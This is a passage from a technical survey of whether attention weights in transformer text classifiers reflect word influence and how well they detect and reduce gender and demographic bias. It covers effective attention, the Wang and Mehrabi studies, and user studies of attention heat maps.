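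The proof doesn't show how different the alternatives are. If most of the weights are close to zero, they can't be reduced much, and the alternatives may look almost the same on a heat map. Brunner and colleagues therefore also measured how much of BERT's attention was irrelevant to the heads' outputs. They split each row of weights into a part that cancels out in the sum and a remainder, which they called effective attention. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, but the correlation between them fell as texts got longer. Effective attention didn't include the separator token's large share in the middle layers or the peaks for punctuation in the last few layers.

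*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis ignores how a transformer generates its weights. The transformer computes them from query and key vectors, so a set of weights is a real alternative only if those vectors can produce it. When the paper includes this step, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection, this limits the proof because the model may be unable to generate the alternative weights, even though they are mathematically possible.

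### An attempt to restore uniqueness

Effective attention weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed a variant called efficient attention, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. All weightings that give the same output from the same states then reduce to a single set of weights that sums to one. Naim and Asher tested it on four of the datasets from the 2019 dispute, using an architecture like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and found that replacing the learned weights with the efficient ones hardly changed the predictions.

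They also say they have proved that efficient weights are never negative, but this is false. Take the classifier from the start of this section, in which "She", "R.N." and "Ohio" would give log-odds of 2, 4 and 0, and suppose their weights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The output is 3.7. The weights can change without affecting the output or their sum only in the proportions −2, 1 and 1. Removing the component in that direction leaves weights of 0.33, 0.76 and −0.09, so the weight of "Ohio" is negative.

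Uniqueness doesn't make the weights a better explanation either, because removing the part that has no effect still leaves out what the words contribute. The two weightings that gave log-odds of 2.0 both reduce to one third for each word. A heat map of those weights would be the same colour throughout, although "R.N." supports nurse twice as strongly as "She" and "Ohio" doesn't support it at all. Naim and Asher observe that efficient attention tends to be fairly uniform.

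### What the weights leave out in a simple classifier

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out exactly what attention weights leave out in a small transformer-like classifier with one layer of attention and a linear output. This classifier should be a favourable case for attention because no earlier layer mixes the words. They derived formulas for several other explanation methods and compared them with the weights.

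One such method, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's embedding. With a single attention head, their result simplifies to

$$s_t = \alpha_t \left[\, r_t + u_t\,(r_t - \bar{r}) \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the output that position $t$ would give if it had all the weight, $\bar{r}$ is the actual output, and $u_t$ is the word's attention score before the softmax. The first term is the word's direct contribution. The second arises because changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, but a heat map shows only $\alpha_t$, so it leaves out everything in the bracket, including whether the word counts for or against the label.

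They also analysed LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t r_t - \alpha^{\mathrm{unk}}_t r^{\mathrm{unk}}_t\right)$$

where "unk" refers to the token that LIME puts in place of a masked word. The score compares the original word's contribution with that of its replacement. If $r_t$ is zero, the size of $\alpha_t$ makes no difference, since the output layer ignores whatever attention passes on from that word. In one of their examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, while the gradient methods and LIME all ranked another word higher.

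The formulas don't carry over directly to BERT, which has many layers, residual connections and non-linear steps. The LIME formula also assumes that no word is repeated, although it still worked reasonably well in experiments with repeated words. These limits don't weaken the main point, because adding layers wouldn't put the missing information back into the weights. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (November 2026) gives an even simpler case, in which two tokens have identical value vectors, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. Even when the attention step's output does change, the difference may have no effect on later steps.

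### Whether to use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of the debate was unnecessary. In most papers on attention as explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient methods, relevance propagation and leave-one-out were designed for that purpose. They typically follow the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Researchers had also been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, which raises the question of why they didn't use the gradients instead.

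Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights as explanations. Bastings and Filippova note that computing gradients takes one line of code in a standard library, and one backward pass in addition to the forward pass that attention already requires. They don't object to studying what attention heads do, and they accept that attention may suit other users and purposes. They cite one experiment in which highlighting based on attention trained with human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

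They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. Gradient × input measures saliency, an estimate of what the word contributed to the output. A classifier can be very sensitive to a position where the current word contributes almost nothing. Someone asking why a biography got the label "nurse" wants saliency, so the choice of gradient method matters even after they give up on attention.

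None of these alternatives is a gold standard. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They also cite experiments in which researchers manipulated gradient-based and other attributions almost at will while barely changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace's alternative attention distributions show a similar effect. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge similar weaknesses, including that deleting words produces unnatural texts.

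Their argument still seems right for anyone who can run the classifier and compute gradients. The other methods are designed to measure a word's effect on the output, although their estimates can be wrong. An attention weight measures something else, and it matches the word's effect only under conditions that the user would have to check with one of the other methods anyway.

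## Using attention to find reliance on gendered or demographic words

Attention weights could be useful for finding bias even though they are a weak general measure of influence. Someone checking a classifier for bias wants to know whether the prediction depends on a few particular words, such as "she" or "Muslim", so the weights don't need to rank every word of the text correctly.

### Inspecting attention in occupation classifiers

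In Bias in Bios, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from biographies. They then used attention to look for remaining words that the occupation classifier relied on as proxies for gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues began with the network that predicts a person's gender from the scrubbed biographies. They added up the attention each word received across the test texts and took the words with the largest totals as candidates. In repeated runs these were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then compared an occupation classifier trained on full biographies with one trained on scrubbed biographies. The scrubbed version put more attention on "women" in all 28 occupations. It also put slightly more on "wife" and "husband". They concluded that the classifier uses such words as proxies for gender when explicit gender indicators are missing.

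Some of this increase would happen anyway, because attention weights sum to one. If "she", "her" and the other deleted words had held 20% of the attention, deleting them would raise every remaining weight by a quarter, even if the classifier were otherwise unchanged. This could explain a small increase, such as the one for "husband", more easily than a large one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave full biographies to the version trained on scrubbed ones. It had never seen "she" in training, but it put much more attention on the word than the version that had seen it. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from separate text and contained information about "she". Deleting pronouns from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore them later.

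Inspecting attention weights is a good way to find gendered words that a classifier may rely on. The deletion list contained eleven words besides first names, and the attention weights led to several others that reveal gender. But a large weight on "women" doesn't show that the word changed any prediction, or which occupation it favoured. A linear classifier is easier to interpret because the sign of each word's coefficient shows whether the word raises or lowers the probability of an occupation. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) used such coefficients to compare occupation classifiers and found that words like "mom", "wife", "husband" and "daughter" influenced some of them more strongly than others. Even these coefficients describe one word at a time, so they can miss the combined influence of several words.

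Attention to a gendered word doesn't prove that the classifier treats men and women unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues found attention on "women" even in occupations where the true positive rates for men and women differed little or not at all. They suggest that the classifier may use gender to separate similar occupations with different proportions of women, such as physician and surgeon. "Women" can also be legitimate evidence, since a biography that mentions women's health may be describing a medical speciality.

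### Two errors in reading the weights

A high attention weight can lead someone to blame a word that has no effect. Suppose "She" has a weight of 0.45, but "He" would get the same weight and the final layer would respond to it in the same way. A heat map would colour "She" most strongly, even though replacing it with "He" wouldn't change the prediction.

The opposite error is to clear a word that matters. Suppose an encoder mixes information between words, and the attention weights are 0.05 for "She" and 0.60 for "R.N.". By themselves, these two positions would give log-odds of 2 and 3 in favour of nurse, and the other positions would give 0. The output is

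$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.60 \times 3 = 1.9$$

Now replace "She" with "He" and keep the weights the same. The pronoun's position gives −2. The position of "R.N." gives only 1, because its state contains information about the pronoun:

$$0.05 \times (-2) + 0.60 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The probability of nurse falls from 0.87 to 0.62, so the individual unfairness is 0.25. Only 0.2 of the 1.4 drop in log-odds comes through the pronoun's own position. An auditor who saw the pronoun's attention weight of 0.05 would probably conclude that it hardly mattered.

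Proxy words can lead to the same mistake. In artificial data, Mehrabi and colleagues found that removing a sensitive feature made little difference to a classifier's bias when a correlated feature remained.

### Comparing word scores with the effect of a swap

Testing how well attention detects bias requires a measure of bias that doesn't depend on attention. Wang and colleagues used individual unfairness, the change in the predicted probability when another group's words replace the sensitive ones. They tested whether word scores could identify the texts where this change was large.

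They used Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two datasets of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They selected comments that mentioned a group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments containing slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

Wang and colleagues trained two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers on labelled comments. In an encoder model, every position can draw on the whole text. They also used Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3, which are decoder models and process text from left to right. They asked these models in a prompt whether a comment was toxic and used the yes or no answer as the label.

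They computed 16 kinds of word score:

- attention weights, attention rollout and attention flow
- gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLift (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input), each in two versions
- occlusion, with its sign and without it
- KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP
- DecompX for encoder models and Progressive Inference for decoder models, two methods designed for transformers

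The gradient methods and DeepLift have two versions because they produce a number for every dimension of a word's embedding. One version averages these numbers, so positive and negative values can cancel. The other takes their norm, the length of the vector they form, which is never negative.

If a comment contained several sensitive words, Wang and colleagues used the score with the largest absolute value. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between this score and individual unfairness for each combination of group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. A Pearson correlation of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives selected results for race in Civil Comments.

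| Score on the sensitive word | BERT | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

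In BERT, plain attention did as well as signed occlusion and better than the gradient norm, but in Qwen3 it was much worse than either. Rollout and flow had almost no relationship with bias in Qwen3. Their average was about 0.03, which is roughly what even unrelated scores would give if each combination contained 1,000 comments, because the average ignores signs.

Attention did well in BERT here, despite doing poorly in other tests, partly because individual unfairness measures how far the probability moves, regardless of direction. Attention weights have no sign, which makes them misleading as a list of reasons for a label but doesn't matter for this measure. Wang and colleagues use the measure's lack of direction to explain why the averaged gradients, which have to get the direction right, performed poorly.

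Comment length may also contribute to the correlation. Attention weights sum to one, so a sensitive word tends to get a larger weight in a ten-word comment than in a hundred-word one. Swapping a word probably also changes the prediction more in a short comment. Together, these effects could produce a correlation even if the weights were bad at distinguishing words in the same comment. Wang and colleagues tried normalising the scores and found that the raw scores worked best, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

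They don't say why attention does so much worse in Qwen3. Attention sinks are a likely cause, since they take up much of the weight in decoder models. The prompt also contains instructions and a question, which compete with the comment for attention. Whatever the reason, a result for attention in BERT doesn't necessarily hold for a large language model.

The correlations for Qwen3 are low even for the best methods, but these methods can still help sort predictions by unfairness. When Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 predictions about race by the gradient norm, the top half had an average individual unfairness of 5.02 percentage points and the bottom half only 0.09. Prompting Qwen3 to report whether stereotypes had influenced its answer was far less informative. The output was yes for 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and those had lower average unfairness than the others.

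All these results depend on a list of sensitive words, but the list need not be complete. For gender, Wang and colleagues measured unfairness by swapping words from a vocabulary of 222 words per gender, but took scores only from five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"). Using only these pronouns made little difference to how well the scores detected bias. The comparison doesn't test for bias from proxy words outside the larger vocabulary.

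### Faithfulness and bias detection

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between an explanation method's score on either of two faithfulness tests and how well it detects bias, so these scores may not help in choosing a method for this purpose. The tests were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Eggen and colleagues also used, and Wang and colleagues ran them by masking between 5% and 50% of each comment's words.

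In BERT, DecompX had the best comprehensiveness of all the methods, at 16.08, but its correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.40. Attention had a lower comprehensiveness, 4.50, but a higher correlation, 0.62. The mismatch is even clearer for occlusion, where dropping the sign of its scores lowered comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved bias detection, from 0.62 to 0.66.

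The comprehensiveness and bias detection tests measure different things. Comprehensiveness is high when a method ranks the words that support the label first. If the scores have no signs, words that count against the label can rank just as high, and masking them raises the label's probability. For bias detection, the direction of a gendered or demographic word's effect doesn't matter, and neither do the scores of other words. The bias test also replaces one group's words with another's instead of masking them.

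Wang and colleagues therefore recommend against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness results alone. That is sensible advice about these two measures, but faithfulness is still relevant. The usual tests don't measure the kind of faithfulness an auditor needs, which is how accurately a score reflects the effect of replacing "she" with "he". A score that measured this effect accurately would detect individual unfairness perfectly.

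### Choosing the fairest of several models

A developer with several versions of a classifier might pick the one that gives sensitive words the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model. Each set included one default version, and the others used methods to reduce bias, including training that spreads attention more evenly.

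For each version, they averaged the absolute scores of the sensitive words over a validation set of 500 comments for race or gender and 200 for religion. They checked whether ranking the versions by this average matched the ranking by individual unfairness on separate test comments. For comparison, they also measured individual unfairness directly on the validation set and ranked the versions by it.

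No explanation method consistently matched the direct measurement across models and types of bias, though some did well in particular cases, such as the gradient norm for race and religion in BERT. For the decoder models, the direct measurement put all four versions in the right order. It was also the best way to identify the fairest version.

Scores can be informative within one model but fail to rank different models, because they have no common scale. Suppose classifier A gives pronouns a weight of 0.2 and classifier B gives them 0.1. If neither classifier mixes information between words, swapping one pronoun for another changes the prediction by the weight times the difference between what each pronoun would predict alone. If that difference is 1 in A and 3 in B, the effects are 0.2 and 0.3, so B is more biased even though it gives pronouns less attention. Wang and colleagues suggest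 that methods for reducing bias change how a model's scores behave, which makes comparisons between versions of the model unreliable.

Measuring reliance directly, by swapping the words and comparing the classifier's outputs, also takes little compute. With two groups, it needs one extra pass per text. Occlusion took much longer than computing attention (0.330 seconds per comment versus 0.027 in BERT, and 4.204 versus 0.112 in Qwen3), but those occlusion times are for scoring every word. Anyone who already has a list of words to swap gains little by looking at attention first. Attention is more useful when nobody knows which words to test, as in the search for proxies in Bias in Bios.

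### Training a classifier to attend less to sensitive words

If a classifier relies too much on sensitive words, a developer could train it to give them lower scores. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term measures errors in the predicted labels. The second is the average size of the scores on the sensitive words, so when the scores are attention weights, the penalty grows with the attention on words like "black" or "she". The constant $\alpha$ (not an attention weight here) sets the penalty's strength. They chose its value using a combined measure of accuracy and fairness on validation comments. They trained each classifier three times.

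Penalising attention reduced bias substantially in BERT, with little loss of accuracy, and penalising attention flow also worked well. Across explanation methods, the penalties most consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed. Gradient × input gave the most stable balance of accuracy and fairness across models. Wang and colleagues got better results than an earlier study, which they attribute to choosing the strength of the penalty by fairness as well as accuracy.

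In BERT, one penalty on integrated gradients reduced the gap in missed toxic comments about race from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the gap in accuracy between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the versions selected to keep that gap small.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the detection test on the BERT classifiers they had trained to be less racially biased. Attention became much worse at identifying the predictions that were still biased, especially in classifiers trained with a penalty on attention-based scores. Occlusion and most of the gradient norms remained effective.

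The penalty favors a low attention weight on a sensitive word, however much the word actually influences the prediction. Suppose that before this training, the sensitive words in three comments have attention weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and the individual unfairness is 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20. The weights rank the comments correctly by unfairness. After training, all three weights are 0.01, and the individual unfairness is 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. Average unfairness has fallen by more than half, but the weights no longer show which comment has the most left, because training lowered them directly. Occlusion is more reliable here because it removes the word and measures how the output changes.

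Wang and colleagues' results and the earlier work they cite indicate that a classifier can rely on sensitive words while giving them little attention, and that it can be deliberately designed to do so. A developer who uses attention to reduce bias should therefore check the result with a different measure, preferably by swapping the sensitive words.

The same caution applies to training that rewards attention instead of penalising it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes a method that trains attention to match the words people marked as justifying a label, and reports explanations 2.4 times better than existing ones. As with Mihaila's ExpNet, matching people's markings more closely isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

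### Whether attention displays help people

Wang and colleagues' main tests used a computer to compare scores with bias, but in practice a person often looks at a heat map and decides whether to trust the classifier.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested real attention weights with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review, with help from XLNet, a transformer classifier. The display highlighted words in each abstract according to their attention in the last layer, averaged over heads. The experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the classifier's predicted probability were, from 1 to 5.

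Ratings for the highlights peaked at about 3, while the predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. Ratings also varied with the form of display. For systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75, although bars show the size of a weight more precisely. Shading also seemed less mentally demanding than plain text (37 against 46), but the experts felt they performed better with plain text.

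These ratings come from only five people, and they measure how helpful the highlights felt, not whether they improved decisions. XLNet also had an average F1 score of 0.97, so the experts had few mistakes to catch. The study still suggests that people don't automatically find attention displays convincing, even when the classifier is good.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tested understanding more directly. Participants saw reviews with highlighted words while learning how a classifier behaved. They then predicted its labels for new reviews without highlights and edited reviews to make it less confident. For a simple linear classifier, seeing the word coefficients helped people make better edits. For BERT, several popular kinds of highlighting did no better than no explanation. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) similarly found no gain in trust or reliance among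 180 participants. Despite its title, the study tested heat maps of bird photographs made with methods other than attention, so it is weak evidence about attention weights on text.

Wang and colleagues asked whether explanations help people notice racial bias. Annotators looked at 48 comments that BERT or Qwen3 had classified correctly, with highlights from different explanation methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how well their bias ratings correlated with individual unfairness.

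| Explanation shown | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without sign | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

Attention was the hardest explanation to interpret but the second most useful for detecting bias, while the easiest to interpret was among the least useful. People's impressions of an explanation poorly predicted what it helped them find, which supports the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

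The sample is too small to rank the methods reliably. If each comment counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for attention runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with ratings made without an explanation. People may have recognised some of the biased predictions just by reading the comments.

Even when people suspect bias, they may not make better decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who predicted occupations from short biographies with a classifier's help. The explanations highlighted words, though not necessarily by attention weight. According to Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the classifier when the explanations highlighted gendered words instead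 of words relevant to the job. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Participants reacted to the gendered words, which don't show whether a recommendation is wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlights on job-related words had a different drawback, leading people to rely on the classifier in ways that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes.

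## Lowering the attention on chosen words after training

A developer who finds that a classifier relies too heavily on "she" can retrain it with a penalty on the word's attention, as Wang and colleagues did. The developer can also avoid retraining by lowering the attention weight on "she" each time the classifier processes a text, which leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged. Mehrabi and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and published the final version in 2022. They set attention weights to zero to find which features make a classifier unfair, then reduce the attention weights of those features to make it fairer.

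### Finding unfair features and weakening them

The method works on tables as well as text. In a table of census data, each column is a feature, such as a person's occupation or marital status, and the classifier treats the value in that column as if it were a word. It looks up an embedding for each of the $m$ features, places the embeddings side by side in a matrix $E$, and computes

$$H = \tanh(E), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(w^\top H), \qquad r = \tanh(E\alpha^\top)$$

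Here $w$ is a learned vector, $\alpha$ contains one attention weight per feature, and the vector $r$ represents the whole sample. Two more layers turn $r$ into one of two labels.

Mehrabi and colleagues train this classifier once with all the features. They then set the attention weight of feature $k$ to zero in every sample and compare the new labels, $\hat{y}_z^k$, with the original ones, $\hat{y}_o$. Serrano and Smith had also set attention weights to zero, but they were looking for changes in individual labels. Mehrabi and colleagues record how accuracy and fairness change over the whole set of samples. If they measure fairness by demographic parity, the effect of feature $k$ is

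$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{gap}(\hat{y}_o) - \mathrm{gap}(\hat{y}_z^k)$$

where the gap is the parity gap, or the largest one between any two groups if there are more than two. A positive $\Delta_k$ means that the groups' rates are closer together without the feature.

In the earlier example of a parity gap, the classifier labelled 60% of women and 20% of men as nurses, a gap of 0.40. Suppose that setting the attention on pronouns to zero changes these figures to 48% and 32%, a gap of 0.16. The pronouns' effect on the gap is the difference, 0.24. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier does not need the pronouns.

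The correction then has four steps:

1. Compute the attention weights for every sample.
2. For each feature, set its weight to zero in all samples, compute $\Delta_k$, and mark the feature as unfair if $\Delta_k \geq 0$.
3. Multiply the original weights of all marked features by a decay rate $d$, where $0 \leq d < 1$.
4. Compute the final predictions from the new weights.

A decay rate of 0.5 halves the attention on the marked features, and a rate of 0 removes it. A developer can try several rates to get different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness from one trained classifier. The same steps work with other fairness measures, including the true positive rate difference.

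The rule in step 2 marks too many features, because it includes those with $\Delta_k = 0$. Suppose every nurse's biography contains both "R.N." and "nursing", and the classifier needs only one of them. Removing either word alone changes no labels, so the algorithm marks both. With a decay rate of 0, the classifier then loses all its good evidence. The algorithm would also mark any word that doesn't occur in the samples. Marking only features whose effect exceeds a small positive threshold would avoid most of these mistakes.

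### A worked example

Take the attention weights computed earlier for "She is an R.N. in Ohio": 0.45 for "She", 0.27 for "R.N.", 0.10 for "Ohio" and 0.06 for each of the other three words. Suppose again that the classifier doesn't mix words and that its output is a weighted average of what each word would predict alone. "She" would give log-odds of 2 in favour of nurse, "R.N." would give 4, and the other words would give 0. The output is

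$$0.45 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 4 = 1.98$$

which is a probability of 0.88 for nurse. If "He" gets the same weight but gives log-odds of −2, the output for the man's biography is 0.18, a probability of 0.54.

Multiplying the pronoun's weight by a decay rate of 0.2 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.09, so the six weights now sum to 0.64. The algorithm does not change the other weights, but one could divide all six by 0.64 so that they sum to one again. The table gives the results for both versions, and for a decay rate of 0.

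| Decay rate | Weights rescaled | Probability of nurse, "She" | Probability of nurse, "He" | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0 | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

Both versions reduce the bias by about the same amount, but the classifier is less confident without rescaling because the evidence from "R.N." no longer makes up for the weight taken from the pronoun.

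The missing weight can even change the label. An output layer usually adds a constant, whatever the text contains, and the constant keeps its full strength when the attention weights shrink. If the constant is −3 (in favour of dentist), then setting the pronoun's weight to zero without rescaling gives

$$0.27 \times 4 + 0.45 \times (-3) = -0.27$$

and the label changes to dentist for both the woman and the man. The edit has made the classifier treat them equally, but it now gets both wrong. And if "she" typically receives more attention than "he", women's biographies lose more total weight than men's, which could create a new difference between the groups.

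Rescaling avoids this problem. Multiplying a weight by $d$ and rescaling gives the same result as adding $\ln d$ to the word's score before the softmax. For a decay rate of 0.2, that lowers the score of "She" from 2 to 0.39. It isn't clear whether Mehrabi and colleagues rescaled the weights after lowering them. Their written algorithm has no rescaling step, but their diagram of the search for unfair features shows one after the weights are set to zero.

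### Two tests with artificial data

To check whether the search finds the right features, Mehrabi and colleagues created two datasets in which they controlled how the features were related. Each has a sensitive feature $f_1$, a useful feature $f_2$ and a random-noise feature $f_3$.

In one dataset, $f_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct label matches it 90% of the time. The sensitive feature, $f_1$, is unrelated to both, but it equals 1 in 90% of the samples, so the other group is small. A classifier that followed $f_2$ would be 90% accurate and have no parity gap on average. The trained classifier also used $f_1$, probably because a small group makes chance patterns in the training data more likely. Setting the attention on $f_1$ to zero made the predicted labels fairer. Doing the same to $f_2$ greatly reduced accuracy and made the labels less fair, because the classifier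 then had to rely on $f_1$. Removing $f_3$ had almost no effect.

In the other dataset, the useful feature $f_2$ is a proxy for the sensitive feature. It again takes each value half the time, but now the sensitive feature matches it 90% of the time and the label matches it 70% of the time. The proxy caused most of the unfairness. Removing the sensitive feature barely changed fairness or accuracy, while removing $f_2$ greatly reduced both the parity gap and the accuracy.

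A classifier that follows $f_2$ exactly and ignores $f_1$ gives the positive label to 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Its parity gap is 0.80, although it never uses the sensitive feature. The positive label is correct for 66% of the first group and 34% of the second, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap of 0.32.

Removing the proxy helps here only because the classifier isn't retrained afterward. If it were retrained without $f_2$, the most predictive remaining feature would be $f_1$, the sensitive feature. A classifier that followed $f_1$ would be 66% accurate, close to the original 70%, but its parity gap would be 1, the largest possible. Removing a feature from a trained classifier can therefore have the opposite effect on fairness from retraining without that feature.

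These tests support the search for unfair features in a simple setting, with three features and no mixing between them. In the dataset with the proxy, however, removing the unfairness also removes most of the accuracy, because the feature that causes the unfairness is the only one with direct information about the label.

### The cost in accuracy

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the full method on UCI Adult, a census dataset where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The three features whose removal most improved parity between men and women were relationship, marital status and sex. The first two are proxies for sex.

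With the attention on all marked features set to zero, the parity gap was only 0.012, but accuracy was 0.77. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted the lower income would be nearly as accurate and have no gap. An older post-processing method by Hardt and colleagues had almost the same results, with a gap of 0.013 and an accuracy of 0.77. The attention edit reduced the true positive rate difference more than the older method did, to 0.020 compared with 0.064, but with slightly lower accuracy, 0.81 compared with 0.83.

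Another test used hospital and insurance records to predict how ill patients were, with patients grouped into nine age ranges. The edit lowered the parity gap from more than 0.5 to 0.04, but accuracy fell from about 0.76 to 0.68.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't achieve the best compromise between accuracy and parity on the census data. They suggest weakening an unfair feature only if it contributes little to accuracy. This would probably help, but it would also leave in place the proxies most useful for prediction.

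The algorithm uses the test samples to decide which features to mark. A feature can seem unfair in one set of samples by chance, so choosing features and measuring the improvement on the same data makes the edit look better than it would on new data. The search also requires each person's group membership and, for the true positive rate difference, the correct labels. The method doesn't need group membership during training, which is an advantage, but a developer still has to collect it for a separate set of samples before making the edit.

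### Nurses and dentists

For text, Mehrabi and colleagues used biographies of nurses and dentists from Bias in Bios to compare three classifiers. They trained the first on the original biographies and left it unchanged. For the second, the attention edit, they trained on the same biographies but lowered the attention weights of gendered words at test time. For the third, a baseline from De-Arteaga and colleagues, they masked names and gendered words before training. The table gives the differences in true positive rate between men and women and the accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

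| Classifier | Nurse gap | Dentist gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1905 (0.059) | 0.0474 (0.025) | 0.958 (0.011) |
| Masking before training | 0.0616 (0.025) | 0.0380 (0.016) | 0.946 (0.011) |
| Attention edit after training | 0.0251 (0.020) | 0.0202 (0.010) | 0.951 (0.013) |

The attention edit removed 87% of the nurse gap, and masking removed 68%. Compared with no correction, the edit's improvement for nurses is nearly three times the largest standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be chance. The edit's advantage over masking is less certain. If the figures come from five training runs, as in the experiments on tables, the edit is ahead by about 2.5 standard errors for nurses and 2.1 for dentists, which is suggestive, but five is a small number of runs. The differences in accuracy are all close to one standard deviation or smaller, so the experiment doesn't show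 that the edit is more accurate than masking or that it reduces accuracy.

The experiment tests only half of the method, because the gendered words came from a list supplied with the dataset and the algorithm didn't have to find them. Finding them would be harder in text than in a table. A table has the same columns for everyone, but the fifth word of a biography could be anything, so each feature would have to be a vocabulary word, wherever it occurs. Most words occur in only a few biographies, so they can change only a few labels. The search would have to distinguish these effects from chance across thousands of words, and its rule would mark every word that had no effect.

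Nurses and dentists are also an easy pair. Their biographies contain many distinctive words, such as "R.N.", so a classifier can do well without the pronouns. Telling physicians from surgeons is harder because their biographies use similar vocabulary. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used that pair and removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender more informative. When they anonymised the gendered words, the accuracy of a classifier like the one by Mehrabi and colleagues fell from 96.3% to 93.8%. The drop was larger than for nurses and dentists, though partly because of how Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues constructed the data.

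Mehrabi and colleagues also show heat maps of the three words with the most attention. Without a correction, most of these words are gendered, and after the edit they include "R.N.". But the edit directly lowers the weights of gendered words, so other words must move into the top three. The heat maps would look much the same whether or not the edit had reduced the bias.

### Deleting the words instead

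Because this classifier has no encoder, setting the weight of "She" to zero and rescaling the others has the same effect as deleting the word from the text. Anyone who can submit texts to the classifier can delete the word without access to the weights.

The biography experiment lacks this comparison. Mehrabi and colleagues object that masking is inefficient because it requires a new masked dataset or a new training run for each sensitive attribute. That is true of masking before training, but a developer can also keep the original classifier and delete the gendered words from each new biography. This doesn't require retraining either, and it would give the same results as an attention edit that sets those words' weights to zero and rescales the rest. An attention edit has an advantage over deletion only when the decay rate is above zero, because a developer can then reduce the influence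 of a word like "women", which can also be legitimate evidence of an occupation, without removing it. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report the decay rate they used for the biographies.

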